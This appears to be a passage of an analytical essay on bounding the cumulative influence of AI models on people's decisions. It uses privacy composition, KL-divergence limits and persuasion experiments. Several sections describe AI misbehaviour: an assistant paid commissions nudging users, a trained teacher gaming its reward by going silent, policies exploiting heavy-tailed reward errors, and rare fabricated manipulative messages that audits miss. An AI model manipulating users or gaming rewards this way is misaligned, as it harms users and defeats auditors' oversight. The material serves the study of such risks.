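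An auditor could instead count every nudge as if the person had already reached the highest susceptibility they might reach. If that is four times the level measured at the start, as it was for the simulated users of a recommender system in Carroll and colleagues' work, the auditor has to enter 0.20 for each nudge measured at 0.05. A budget of 1.0 then covers five nudges instead of 20.

### Who keeps the account, and when may it start again?

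If someone takes advice from five assistants, each with its own budget of 1.0, their total epsilon may be 5. Vadhan and Wang prove that the epsilons also add up in the corresponding privacy problem, where an analyst alternates between systems that different organisations run on data about some of the same people. The proof changes the data behind one system at a time, much like the chain of 101 versions of the job decision, and the deltas grow as they do in the group bound.

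Their result shows how to calculate a shared total, but somebody still has to collect the figures and divide the budget, and no single provider can do this from its own records. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) note in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a conversation log leaves out other sources of advice, other events in the user's life and how she interprets what she reads. They argue that individually acceptable replies may add up to harm over long use, though they present this as a possibility to investigate, not a demonstrated effect. Separate accounts could miss a large influence. If one assistant had told the woman that the clinic that treated her son's illness existed, and another had told her that it accepted only residents, each provider would have measured an epsilon of 0, while her log-odds of accepting the job rose by 4.6.

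The user's own device seems the most natural place to keep the account, following the local filters of Feldman and Zrnic. Every assistant would have to report the epsilon of each nudge to the device, which would refuse further nudges once the shared budget ran out. But providers would have an incentive to report low figures, and checking them would require letting another system read all of the user's conversations. A regulator could keep the accounts instead, but this would create a central record of who is easily influenced. Oberman adds that the people who enforce a limit may use AI advice themselves, so they could become less willing to enforce it as their own reliance grows.

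Privacy loss does not shrink with time, because a published statistic stays published. Feldman and Zrnic describe a tracker that starts a new filter whenever the old one runs out, but each restart adds another full budget to the running total. Influence on a future decision, however, can fade as old remarks lose their effect. If each nudge loses a tenth of its strength per day, the auditor can multiply yesterday's total by 0.9 before adding today's nudge. A daily nudge of 0.10 to the log-odds then never takes the total above 1.0, and the assistant could continue indefinitely, provided the auditor has not overestimated how quickly the user forgets.

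The total epsilon for a sequence of choices can only grow, because each day's choice adds its own. Wiping the assistant's memory or giving the user a break cannot undo choices she has already made. Suppose the reliance of the woman with the savings grows by 0.01 per message but returns to zero after every ten messages. Her reliance never exceeds 9% when she makes a choice, but there is a 99% chance that she has cashed in her savings by the hundredth message.

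## Bounding what the AI says instead of how the person responds

All the accounts so far need a cap on how strongly each nudge affects the person, and her susceptibility may change before anyone measures it. The AI's behaviour is much easier to measure. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word fragment, or token, and then draws one at random. A company can therefore work out exactly how likely its assistant was to send a given message, and how likely a different AI would have been to send it at that point in the conversation. If the two probabilities are similar for every message, the person's decisions must be similar too, whatever she is like.

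This approach compares a deployed AI with a reference AI. They could be the two careers assistants mentioned earlier, one of which earns a commission from employers. The approach bounds the difference between them, whether or not the reference AI gives good advice.

### Why the person's replies cancel out

Let m₁, m₂, … be the AI's messages and u₁, u₂, … the woman's replies. Write π for the deployed AI's probabilities, π₀ for the reference AI's, and h for the probability of each of her replies given everything said so far. With the deployed AI, the probability of the whole conversation is

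P = π(m₁) × h(u₁ | m₁) × π(m₂ | m₁, u₁) × h(u₂ | m₁, u₁, m₂) × …

With the reference AI, the probability Q is the same product with π₀ in place of π. The h factors are identical, because the same person has seen the same messages. Dividing one product by the other leaves only the AIs' probabilities:

P / Q = π(m₁) / π₀(m₁) × π(m₂ | m₁, u₁) / π₀(m₂ | m₁, u₁) × …

Suppose the assistant with the commission opens with a favourable remark about the job 60% of the time, and the one without it 50% of the time. The woman then has a 90% chance of asking to hear more. If she does, the assistants make another favourable remark 70% and 50% of the time, respectively. This exchange has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 37.8%, with the first assistant and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 22.5%, with the second, a ratio of 1.68. The ratio would be the same if her chance of asking to hear more were 10%, so the auditor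 doesn't need to know that number.

The argument holds for any h. She may remember every remark, grow more reliant with each message, or follow a fixed threshold with no randomness. These possibilities were a problem in the earlier accounts because they changed how strongly she would respond to the next nudge, but here the same messages change her in the same way whichever AI sent them. Her final decision depends only on the conversation and on things unaffected by which AI she has. By the post-processing property, the decision can't differ more between the two worlds than the conversation does.

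The cancellation requires a complete record. If the assistant also emails her husband, or delays a reply to make her anxious, the email and the delay count as messages. If it keeps notes from earlier conversations, the account has to start with those conversations. The cancellation also assumes that she responds to the same words in the same way in both worlds. If a company advertises its new assistant as far wiser than the old one, she may give more weight to the same advice, which would break this assumption.

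The reference AI must also be able to send any message the deployed AI sends. If the reference AI never mentions the job, a single remark about the job from the deployed AI makes the ratio infinite. The method therefore can't compare an AI with silence, and it doesn't measure how much talking to either AI changes a person.

### The same step in data analysis

Computer scientists had already applied this argument to a different problem. Scientists often choose their next analysis after seeing the results of the last one, which can produce false discoveries if every analysis uses the same data. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, gives the example of an analyst who wants to predict a yes-or-no label from many yes-or-no features. She keeps the features that match the label more than half the time in her data, then predicts whichever answer most of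 them give. If the data are purely random, her predictions will be right half the time on new cases. But with about as many features as data points, they will appear to be right 67% of the time if she tests them on the same data she used to choose the features.

Nobody can write down how an arbitrary analyst picks her next question. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, avoid this problem by letting her see the data only through a differentially private algorithm, which adds noise to its answers. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so her choice of question is private too, however she makes it. Their proof can therefore treat the algorithm and the analyst as a single algorithm. Smith likewise treats the analyst as part of the mechanism, with the complete transcript of her exchange with the algorithm as the output.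 *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017) uses the same kind of transcript and seeks guarantees that hold for every analyst, even a hostile one.

The user of an assistant takes the place of the scientist, and which of the two AIs is replying takes the place of the data. The noise comes from the AI's random choice of words, so the designer knows its distribution exactly, as in privacy accounting. If both AIs always sent their most likely message, there would be no noise, and the guarantee would fail at the first message on which they differed.

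### Adding up KL divergence

An auditor could cap the ratio for every possible message and use the composition theorems for epsilon. But a language model can produce an enormous number of messages, and a few of them will probably have extreme ratios. KL divergence, the average log-ratio, is a more practical measure. Taking the logarithm of P / Q turns the product into a sum, and averaging over conversations with the deployed AI gives the chain rule:

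KL(P‖Q) = Σ over t of E_P[KL(π(· | past) ‖ π₀(· | past))]

Each term is the KL divergence of one message given the conversation so far, averaged over the deployed AI's conversations. If no message's divergence exceeds 0.01 after any history, the total for k messages is at most 0.01k. An auditor can also estimate the total without experimenting on users, by calculating from logs how likely each message was under the two AIs.

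Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, prove a similar addition rule for analyses of data. They chose to limit KL divergence because this is easier to satisfy than differential privacy but still adds up when each analysis depends on earlier results. Their measure averages over the people in the data, and they warn that this makes it a bad definition of privacy.

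Two standard inequalities limit how far the probability of any event can move for a given total D. Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of √(D/2), and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives √(1 − e^(−D)), which is tighter when D is large. The table uses the smaller of the two and assumes each message adds 0.01 to D.

| Messages | Total KL divergence | Largest shift in any event | Events this likely with the reference AI could become certain |
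|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 7 points | 99% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 32 points | 82% |
| 70 | 0.7 | 59 points | 50% |
| 100 | 1 | 71 points | 37% |
| 200 | 2 | 93 points | 14% |
| 1,000 | 10 | almost 100 points | 0.005% |

After 20 messages, a decision that starts at 50% can reach at most 82%. After 200, the limit on the change in probability is 93 percentage points, which is close to no limit. The last column shows more directly what the total still allows. If an event has probability q with the reference AI, making it certain requires a total of at least ln(1/q). For a 50% decision, that minimum is 0.69, which the total exceeds after 70 messages.

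The bound stays useful over longer conversations if the two assistants differ less at each point. Suppose that at each of 100 points in the woman's conversations, the assistant without the commission makes a favourable remark 50% of the time and the one with the commission does so 51.25% of the time. These are the same probabilities as in the lunch example, so the total divergence is again about 0.03, and no event's probability can shift by more than 12.5 percentage points. If she accepts the job exactly when she hears at least 51 favourable remarks, her chance of accepting rises from 46% to 56%. This shift of about 10 points is close to the bound, even though her decision rule has no randomness.

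In the earlier example, where each nudge was a remark and all 100 pushed in the same direction, the same number of nudges raised her chance of accepting from 50% to 99.3%. Here, each nudge is a slight increase in the chance that an assistant makes a remark, and each assistant makes about half of the possible remarks anyway. The randomness of the messages partly cancels, as the randomness of the lunch orders did. There is no limit on how persuasive each remark can be.

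KL divergence also counts differences that don't influence anyone. If one AI ends every message with "Cheers" and the other does so half the time, each message adds 0.69 to the total. After three messages, the total is above 2, even if the advice is identical. The auditor could instead sort messages into favourable, neutral and unfavourable ones and compare only how often each kind occurs. But if the AIs also word messages of the same kind differently, the smaller total is valid only on the assumption that these differences don't affect the user, which is a claim about her psychology.

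A small average divergence also allows rare, extreme messages. Within a limit of 0.01, the deployed AI could send one message in 1,000 that the reference AI would send only once in about 60 million. Such a message could be an invented story about a relative's illness. Over 200 messages, a user has an 18% chance of receiving at least one. An auditor who checks 500 messages has a 61% chance of finding none, and would then estimate the divergence at about zero.

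### The KL penalty in training

Developers of language models already use this quantity. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted scores. Because the predicted score, or reward, is never quite what people want, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this training:

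average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The number β sets how strict the penalty is. The penalty resembles an influence account with the earlier model as the reference AI, but it is weaker than a cap because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

Some methods also average the penalty over tokens, which makes the total easy to overlook. If the average is 0.01 per token, a 200-token reply has a total of 2, as much as the 200 messages in the table. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, advise developers to think about the total. Their measure covers an agent's whole interaction with its surroundings and takes the worst case over what the agent might observe. The ratio includes only the probabilities of the agent's actions, so the probabilities of what it observes, which would include a person's replies, drop out as they do here.

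Cohen and colleagues tested a fixed limit on total KL divergence with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. One copy acted as a teacher and another as a student. The teacher earned a reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive, so this was a small experiment in training an AI to influence someone's responses. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher's total divergence from the original model couldn't exceed 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

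The teacher learned to say nothing. If it stayed silent, the student often did too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, which was apparently better than the teacher could reliably get by talking. The teacher used much of its budget early on switching to silence. Staying silent then used very little, because the original model also assigns high probability to silence once a conversation is silent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the divergence per token was lower, but empty replies were about as frequent with a budget of 10 and more frequent with a budget of 20. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the trained teacher's 85% of the time with a budget of 10 and 89% with 20.

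For an influence account, both budgets were huge. With a total of 10, behaviour that the original model would show once in 22,000 conversations can become certain. The result is therefore consistent with the chain rule, and it shows how little a budget of that size restrains behaviour. Cohen and colleagues add that real teachers would surely behave this way less than once in 22,000 conversations, so the trained teacher was closer to the model of human conversation than to real humans.

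They prove that this problem can persist however much data the model of human behaviour has seen. Their proof uses an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the humans' actions and gives shorter programs more weight. Each program has a variant that acts identically until some new kind of event happens and then pursues maximum reward. Both fit the data equally well, since the event hasn't happened yet. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant is only slightly longer. With 20 extra bits, it keeps about a millionth of the original program's weight, so an AI can switch to the variant's behaviour with a total divergence from the predictor of about 14 nats, however long it then continues. More data barely raises this figure, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

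No real model is such a predictor, and the Mixtral runs didn't test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple. But the proof identifies a weakness that doesn't depend on those details. A predictor that is unsure what people would do in a new situation has to assign some probability to things they would never do, and training can amplify that probability. If careful human advisers never recommend cashing in a pension early, but a model of them does so 1% of the time, a deployed AI that matches the model has zero KL divergence from it and infinite KL divergence from the advisers. Unlike limits on epsilon, limits on KL divergence can't be chained from one AI to the next.

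Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference that gives each action the lowest probability found in any plausible model of the humans, and assigns the remaining probability to asking for help. With high probability, a cap on divergence from this reference also caps divergence from the real humans. Nobody knows how to compute this reference efficiently. Capping total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation cap, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the humans.

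### When rewards have extreme errors

Even a tiny KL divergence may allow a large gain in reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study rewards that equal the true value of an answer plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed (extreme values are rare, but not extremely rare), some AIs can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence from the reference and almost no gain in true value.

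For instance, suppose that with the reference AI, the reward for a message exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t². A reward above 10,000 then occurs once in 100 million messages. An AI that produces such a reward once in 1,000 messages raises its average reward by at least about 10, with a divergence of about 0.01. It can gain about the same amount with a smaller divergence by producing messages that are rarer and more extreme. Producing a reward above a million once in 100,000 messages, for example, takes a divergence of only 0.00015.

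A company that rewards its assistant for sales might face such a distribution if a few users respond to certain messages by spending their savings. The limit on influence would still hold, since a divergence of 0.00015 cannot shift the probability of any event by more than 0.9 percentage points. But the assistant would gain nearly all its extra reward from the few users it harmed, and a limit of 0.9 percentage points would not protect them from events that normally happen once in a trillion messages.

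If the error is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, a limit on KL divergence does limit the average reward. When the error is also independent of true value, a weaker penalty can lead to higher true value. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. If a model gave the best of this text in 1% of its answers, the divergence would be about 13 and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03. But they doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice, and they warn that future rewards could have heavier tails.

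Developers sometimes drop the penalty altogether. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits it as unnecessary for teaching long chains of reasoning, since a model can move far from where it started during that training. The method also replaces the learned reward with a rule that checks whether the final answer is correct. It reached 50% on a mathematics competition, against 47% for an earlier method that used twice as many training steps. This seems reasonable for checkable mathematics, but a model trained this way has no built-in limit on its distance from a reference model. An auditor could still measure that distance afterwards from the two models' probabilities, though it might be too large to give a useful bound.

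### Counting the possible messages

A cruder bound doesn't require knowing the deployed AI's probabilities. Suppose an assistant can send only two messages, "take the job" and "turn it down", and sends ten of them. The reference AI chooses between them by flipping a fair coin each time. It sends any particular sequence of ten with a probability of 1/1,024, while the deployed AI sends that sequence with a probability of at most 1. The probabilities of the user's replies cancel as before, so no outcome can be more than 1,024 times as likely with the deployed AI as with the reference AI.

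*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same count to protect scientists from false discoveries. If a scientist has received k bits of feedback about her data, the feedback can take at most 2^k forms, so her risk of being misled is at most 2^k times the risk for an analysis fixed in advance. A statistician can offset this factor by collecting enough data to make the original risk tiny, but an auditor of AI advice can't reduce the user's original chance of a bad decision. After ten messages, the bound on a 0.01% chance rises to about 10%, and the bound on a 0.1% chance exceeds 100%, which places no limit on the risk.

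In *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (2009), security researchers Newsome, McCamant and Song used similar counts to measure how much an attacker controls a program. An attacker who can only choose among a few intended values has little influence, while one who can set a value to anything probably controls the program. In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of influence contamination, the flow of untrusted inputs to trusted outputs. They treat it as the counterpart of a leak, in which secret inputs flow to public outputs, and measure both as the information an observer gains about the input by seeing the output.

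That formula can be misleading when applied to advice. If the assistant sends every user the same irresistible argument, the measured contamination is zero, because the message never varies and users' decisions therefore reveal nothing about which one was sent. Channel capacity fixes this by including every message the assistant could have sent. But a yes-or-no decision has a capacity of at most one bit, even when the decision is whether to move to another city. Capacity depends on how many different outcomes an AI could bring about, regardless of how much they matter.

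Adding up single steps can also overstate the total. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a program's first run reveals one bit and its second reveals two, but one of those two is the bit from the first run, so the total is two bits instead of three. Similarly, if both assistants pick one side at the start and then repeat it ten times, there are only two possible sequences, so no outcome can become more than twice as likely. Repetition may make the message more persuasive, but it does so equally for both assistants.

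In *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, Mestel (2019) extends the count to systems in which both sides act repeatedly. If the system itself has no randomness, the capacity is the logarithm of the largest number of different outputs that one party could see while following a fixed strategy. For systems with finitely many internal states, he proves that the capacity grows either in proportion to the length of the interaction or only with the logarithm of that length. He regards logarithmic growth as safe and proportional growth as dangerous.

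An assistant that sends a yes-or-no message every day is of the dangerous kind, with a capacity of 1,000 bits after 1,000 days. A warning light that can come on only once has 1,001 possible histories over the same period, or about 10 bits, the same as ten yes-or-no messages. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a free-text message of 100 tokens can take about 10^470 forms, so counting the possibilities gives no useful limit on influence after even one message. Counting can still be useful for an AI that is restricted to a few buttons, rankings or alerts.

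### A warning from copyright

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposes near access-freeness, a definition that limits each answer but not the total across answers. For each copyrighted work, it compares the deployed model with a safe model that had no access to that work. For every prompt, the divergence between the two models' answers must stay below a limit. If the safe model would almost never reproduce a poem in response to a prompt, the deployed model can't do so often either.

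*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) shows that a model can satisfy this definition and still let a user copy a work word for word, for example through many prompts. Suppose a user asks for a 125-character verse, stored as 1,000 bits, one bit at a time. The safe model guesses and is right half the time, while the deployed model is right 57% of the time, a divergence of just under 0.01 per prompt. If the user asks for each bit 1,001 times and takes the majority answer, she recovers the whole verse with a probability of about 99.6%. Each answer stays within the limit, but the total divergence over about a million answers is almost 10,000.

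Copying a verse in this way takes a determined user, but an assistant that earns a commission could bring up the job unprompted in any number of conversations. A regulator who allowed 0.01 per message without limiting the number of messages would leave the same gap, and each regenerated answer counts as another message. A limit per conversation would also leave the gap open, because the user can start a new conversation.

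For advice, the company could close the gap with a filter that keeps a running total for each user across conversations. Before each message, the filter calculates the divergence between the deployed and reference AIs' probability distributions over the next message and adds it to the total. If the new total would exceed 0.2, the reference AI writes the message instead. Its messages add nothing to the total, so the conversation can continue indefinitely. The total never exceeds 0.2 however the conversations go, so by the chain rule the probability of any decision can't shift by more than 32 percentage points. At 0.01 per message, however, the deployed AI could write only 20 messages per user before the reference AI took over.

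## What experiments can say about the size of one nudge

A cap on the AI's messages requires no measurements of the user, but it only compares one AI with another. To learn how much an assistant changes people's decisions compared with having no assistant, an auditor has to study people. The epsilon of 0.05 in the lunch and job examples was an assumption. Privacy engineers add a known amount of noise to data, but nobody does this to people's choices, so a real value would have to come from experiments. Experiments estimate average effects over a group, whereas the composition theorems need a cap that holds for every person after every history.

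### From an average to a cap

Researchers have measured the effect of one nudge, the position of a search advertisement. Hardt and colleagues take their figures from a 2015 study by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who compared the top slot on the results page with the second. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing ads that only just won the higher slot with ads that only just missed it. The top slot added 0.0048 clicks per search to a base of 0.02326.

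The chance of a click therefore rose from 2.33% to 2.81%. The odds rose by a factor of 1.21, a log-odds shift of about 0.19, nearly four times the nudge in the lunch example. The same shift would raise a probability of 50% to 54.8%.

But 0.19 describes searchers as a group, and very different individual responses could produce the same average.

| How searchers might respond | Average rise | Epsilon for the most affected searcher |
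|---|---|---|
| Everyone's chance rises from 2.33% to 2.81% | 0.48 points | 0.19 |
| One searcher in ten goes from 2.33% to 7.13%, and the rest don't respond | 0.48 points | 1.12 |
| One searcher in 208 goes from never clicking to always clicking, and the rest don't respond | 0.48 points | no finite value |

The click data can't separate these cases, because each search happens only once, with the ad in one slot or the other.

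An experiment does provide a lower bound. Write p_i for person i's chance of clicking in the reference world and p_i′ for her chance with the nudge. The ratio of the group averages is

(p₁′ + … + p_n′) / (p₁ + … + p_n)

The group's ratio is a weighted average of the individual ratios p_i′ / p_i, with more weight on people who were likelier to click anyway, so at least one person's ratio must be as large as the group's. Ignoring sampling error, epsilon for this nudge must therefore be at least 0.19, but the search data don't give an upper limit. Averaging over histories has the same limitation, since a remark can have a larger effect after a miserable day than it does on average.

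When a nudge is measured in log-odds, the shift calculated from a group's average can be smaller than the shift in every person. For example, if half of a population is 95.3% likely to accept a job and the other half is 4.7% likely, a remark that adds 0.5 to everyone's log-odds raises the average chance of accepting from 50% to only 52.3%. Calculated from those averages, the shift in log-odds is 0.09, less than a fifth of the shift in each person. The average moves so little because people with firm views barely change their probabilities.

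Another reason Hardt and colleagues use the click figure only as a lower bound is that performative power is the largest effect of any action open to the platform, and swapping two ads is just one action. Similarly, an assistant can phrase a remark in many ways, so an auditor who tests one wording learns little about the most persuasive one. Hardt and colleagues also have to assume that the ads one person sees don't affect what other people click on.

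### How many people it takes

Small nudges are expensive to detect. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two groups to detect a difference d between two probabilities near p. It allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

To detect a rise from 50% to 51.25%, each group needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.0125², or 25,600 people. Near 50%, the rule simplifies to 64/s² people per group for a log-odds shift of s, so detecting a nudge half as strong takes four times as many people.

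Even with 25,600 people in each group, the estimate is rough. The 95% margin of error on the log-odds shift is about 0.035, so an estimate of 0.05 is compatible with a true shift of 0.015 to 0.085. If 100 such remarks add up in full, a 50% chance of accepting the job could rise to anywhere from 82% to 99.98%. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 307,000 people per group.

Detecting a nudge in rare decisions takes even larger samples. If 1% of people would cash in a pension early, detecting a nudge of 0.05 takes over 600,000 people per group. If 0.1% would, it takes about six million per group. A large platform could run such an experiment, but an outside auditor probably could not.

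An auditor can't solve this by testing one woman repeatedly. Two groups of 25,600 lunches each would take her more than 200 years at one lunch per working day. With 100 lunches, half of them with the meat-free dish listed first, the experiment could reliably detect only a shift of about 28 percentage points or more.

An experiment that finds no harm can also fail to rule out a large effect. If none of 3,000 users makes a ruinous decision after a certain message, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If the rate without the message is one in 100,000, the data are consistent with a hundredfold increase, or an epsilon of 4.6.

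### Randomising every prompt

Micro-randomised trials get more information from each participant by randomising every prompt separately. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* describes a six-week trial of HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk or to break up long periods of sitting. Up to five times a day, the app randomised whether to send each of 44 adults a suggestion, for a total of up to 9,240 randomisations.

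On average, a suggestion raised the number of steps in the next 30 minutes by 14%, or 35 steps on top of 253. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. But at the start of the trial, a suggestion raised the count by 66%, or 167 steps. Both figures would fit an effect that shrank by about 11% per day, though they would fit other patterns too.

*Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* found a similar decline among 93 students who used an app called DIAMANTE. Sending a message initially added 729 steps to the day's total, but the effect shrank over six weeks.

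These results fit a model in which each nudge is a little less effective than the one before, so the total effect levels off. They count against a model in which every nudge has the same strength. If each day's prompts are 11% weaker than the previous day's, all the prompts an app could ever send add up to about nine days' worth at full strength. An auditor who used the six-week average would underestimate the effect of the first prompts by a factor of almost five. Using the initial effect would be safer, provided that users never become more responsive to the prompts.

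This kind of trial suits a sequence of separate choices because it compares a prompt with no prompt after whatever prompts came before. But it averages over those histories instead of finding the worst one. It also misses most of the lasting effect of earlier prompts. If weeks of suggestions turn someone into a regular walker, she also walks more in the half-hours without a prompt, so the change cancels out in the comparison. It would show up only in a comparison with people who never had the app.

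Six weeks may also be too short to show whether a prompt's effect disappears or settles at a low level. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* is the protocol for a successor study, HeartSteps II, which extends the randomisation to a year, after a baseline week in which participants only wear an activity tracker.

### Movement within a conversation

Most persuasion experiments measure people's views once before a conversation and once after it. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) also measured them after every message in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 then argued for the other side. In the group whose message-by-message ratings they analysed, 84 people each received four messages about whether social media are making people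 stupid.

These people moved by an average of about 23 points towards the AI's side, but that average describes neither of the two groups that a clustering method divided them into. In one group, 44 people moved by an average of 4 points. In the other, 40 people moved by an average of 44 points, mostly early on, and then partly drifted back before settling.

For a rough sense of scale, we can treat the ratings as probabilities. A fall from 70 to 26 is then a log-odds shift of 1.9, or about 0.47 per message, which is more than nine times the nudge in the job example. But a rating is not the probability that someone will act, so this calculation doesn't give an epsilon.

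Belief drifted back while the AI was still arguing. If every message had the same strength and its effect merely faded, belief would have risen towards a ceiling and stayed there. So either the later messages were weaker than the earlier ones, or people began to argue back. Moore and colleagues also warn that repeated questions can themselves change people's answers, for instance by encouraging them to settle on one. A clustering method set to produce two clusters will always produce two. The researchers acknowledge that overall movement largely drives the split, and that detecting finer differences in timing would need more data.

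Changes of position also became rarer as conversations went on. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 people to discuss one of 50 controversial topics. Some debated a chatbot that took the opposite side, for at least ten minutes and up to 25 turns. Others debated a chatbot that also knew personal details about them. A control group read a fixed statement opposing their view. Another language model then labelled each turn by whether the person's position had changed. The share of turns with a change fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn.

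This apparent decline in influence may partly reflect changes in the chatbot's own position. By the end, the standard version had moved 1.2 points on a five-point scale towards the person it was debating, and the personalised version had moved 1.5 points. The nudges were therefore weaker in later turns, and people may also have become less responsive. Those who continued for 25 turns may also have differed from those who stopped after five.

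The chatbot's overall effect on opinions was not statistically significant. People who debated the standard version changed their position by 0.87 points, compared with 0.75 in the control group. This doesn't show that influence was close to zero, because the 95% margin of error allows a difference of up to about 0.46 points. The control group also read an AI-written argument, so the comparison measures only what a conversation adds to reading one.

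Some people again changed much more than the average. Six of the 82 people who debated the personalised chatbot traded sides with it, compared with two of the 84 who debated the standard version. Counts this small could differ by chance. But a cap would have to cover those six people, and Jiang and colleagues' average doesn't show changes that large.

The choice of control group also matters in *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), a spoken experiment in which 616 people gave their views on feminism. Some talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, or 16 turns, while a control group recorded their thoughts without an AI. GPT-4o moved opinions in a pro-feminist direction even when it had no instructions to take a side. An auditor who used this version as the reference world would therefore understate how far a pro-feminist assistant moved people compared with no AI. Frantzi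 and colleagues measured opinions only before and after, so their results can't show how the effects of the 16 turns combined.

### What stays behind

Some experiments find that AI advice keeps influencing people after it stops, which makes the accounting harder. The clearest example is *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Half of the sets were more sad, but the AI called about 65% of all sets more sad.

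Participants switched their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's judgement of the same faces, also changed over time. They called 50.7% of the sets sad in the first block of trials with the AI and 61.4% in the last block.

That is a log-odds shift of 0.44 over 300 trials, or about 0.0015 per trial. An experimenter would need roughly 30 million people per group to detect the carry-over from a single trial. About 50 people were enough to detect the accumulated shift because each of them went through the whole sequence. A safety test of single suggestions would have missed an effect that grew to about nine times the size of the nudge in the lunch example.

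The composition theorems can't handle this kind of carry-over without a larger cap. The growth in bias supports a model in which small effects accumulate, but the experiment ended too early to show whether the bias would level off, perhaps near the AI's own 65%. When participants saw answers from other people instead, their bias did not grow, so a cap measured with human advisers may not hold for an AI.

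*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a similar result in a simulated medical task. People classified images of tissue samples with the help of a biased AI. When they later worked without it, they made the same type of error as the AI.

Attitudes can also shift when people write with an AI. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the views they gave in a later survey.

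*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports the same kind of shift in two further experiments with 2,582 people. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. If so, an auditor can't measure influence by counting accepted suggestions. Both studies measured the effect of a whole writing session, so they don't show how much each suggestion contributed.

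*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 writing sessions to see how suggestions enter a text. For each suggestion a writer saw on a topic, the final essay contained about 4.4 more words on that topic, including about two that the writer had typed herself. The odds that a topic appeared at all were 3.97 times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it, a log-odds difference of 1.38.

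That would be a very strong nudge, but the figure is a correlation. The assistant based its suggestions on the text so far, so a writer who was already writing about online bullying would have received more suggestions about it. Bhat and colleagues say their work is not strictly causal. The figure of 4.4 words also comes from a model in which every suggestion counts equally, so it can't show whether later suggestions matter less.

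Their 19 interviews suggest that people's susceptibility can change in opposite directions. One participant read every suggestion in full for the first four sentences, then began to trust the assistant and accepted suggestions without reading them to the end. This resembles the growing reliance in Oberman's model. Three others found the assistant irritating and intrusive. Some participants wrote counterarguments to its suggestions, so a nudge could have moved their text away from the view it favored.

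*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 2,028 adults in Britain talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. It also reports a trial in which another 1,506 talked to the AI once. The researchers adjusted the AI's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal, at five strengths.

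People found moderately relationship-seeking versions of the assistant the most appealing and became most attached to them, while the most intense version put some people off. An auditor who tested only the most extreme version of an assistant could therefore miss the most influential one.

The effects of repeated exposure also varied by measure. At the first session, people rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. About half of this narrowing came from higher ratings for the relationship-avoiding versions rather than lower ratings for the relationship-seeking ones.

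Signs of attachment grew over the same weeks. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points per week, and faster with relationship-seeking versions, but most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. In the first week, reliance (which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice) was 7.2 points higher after emotional conversations than after political ones. In the fourth week, the difference was 10.1 points.

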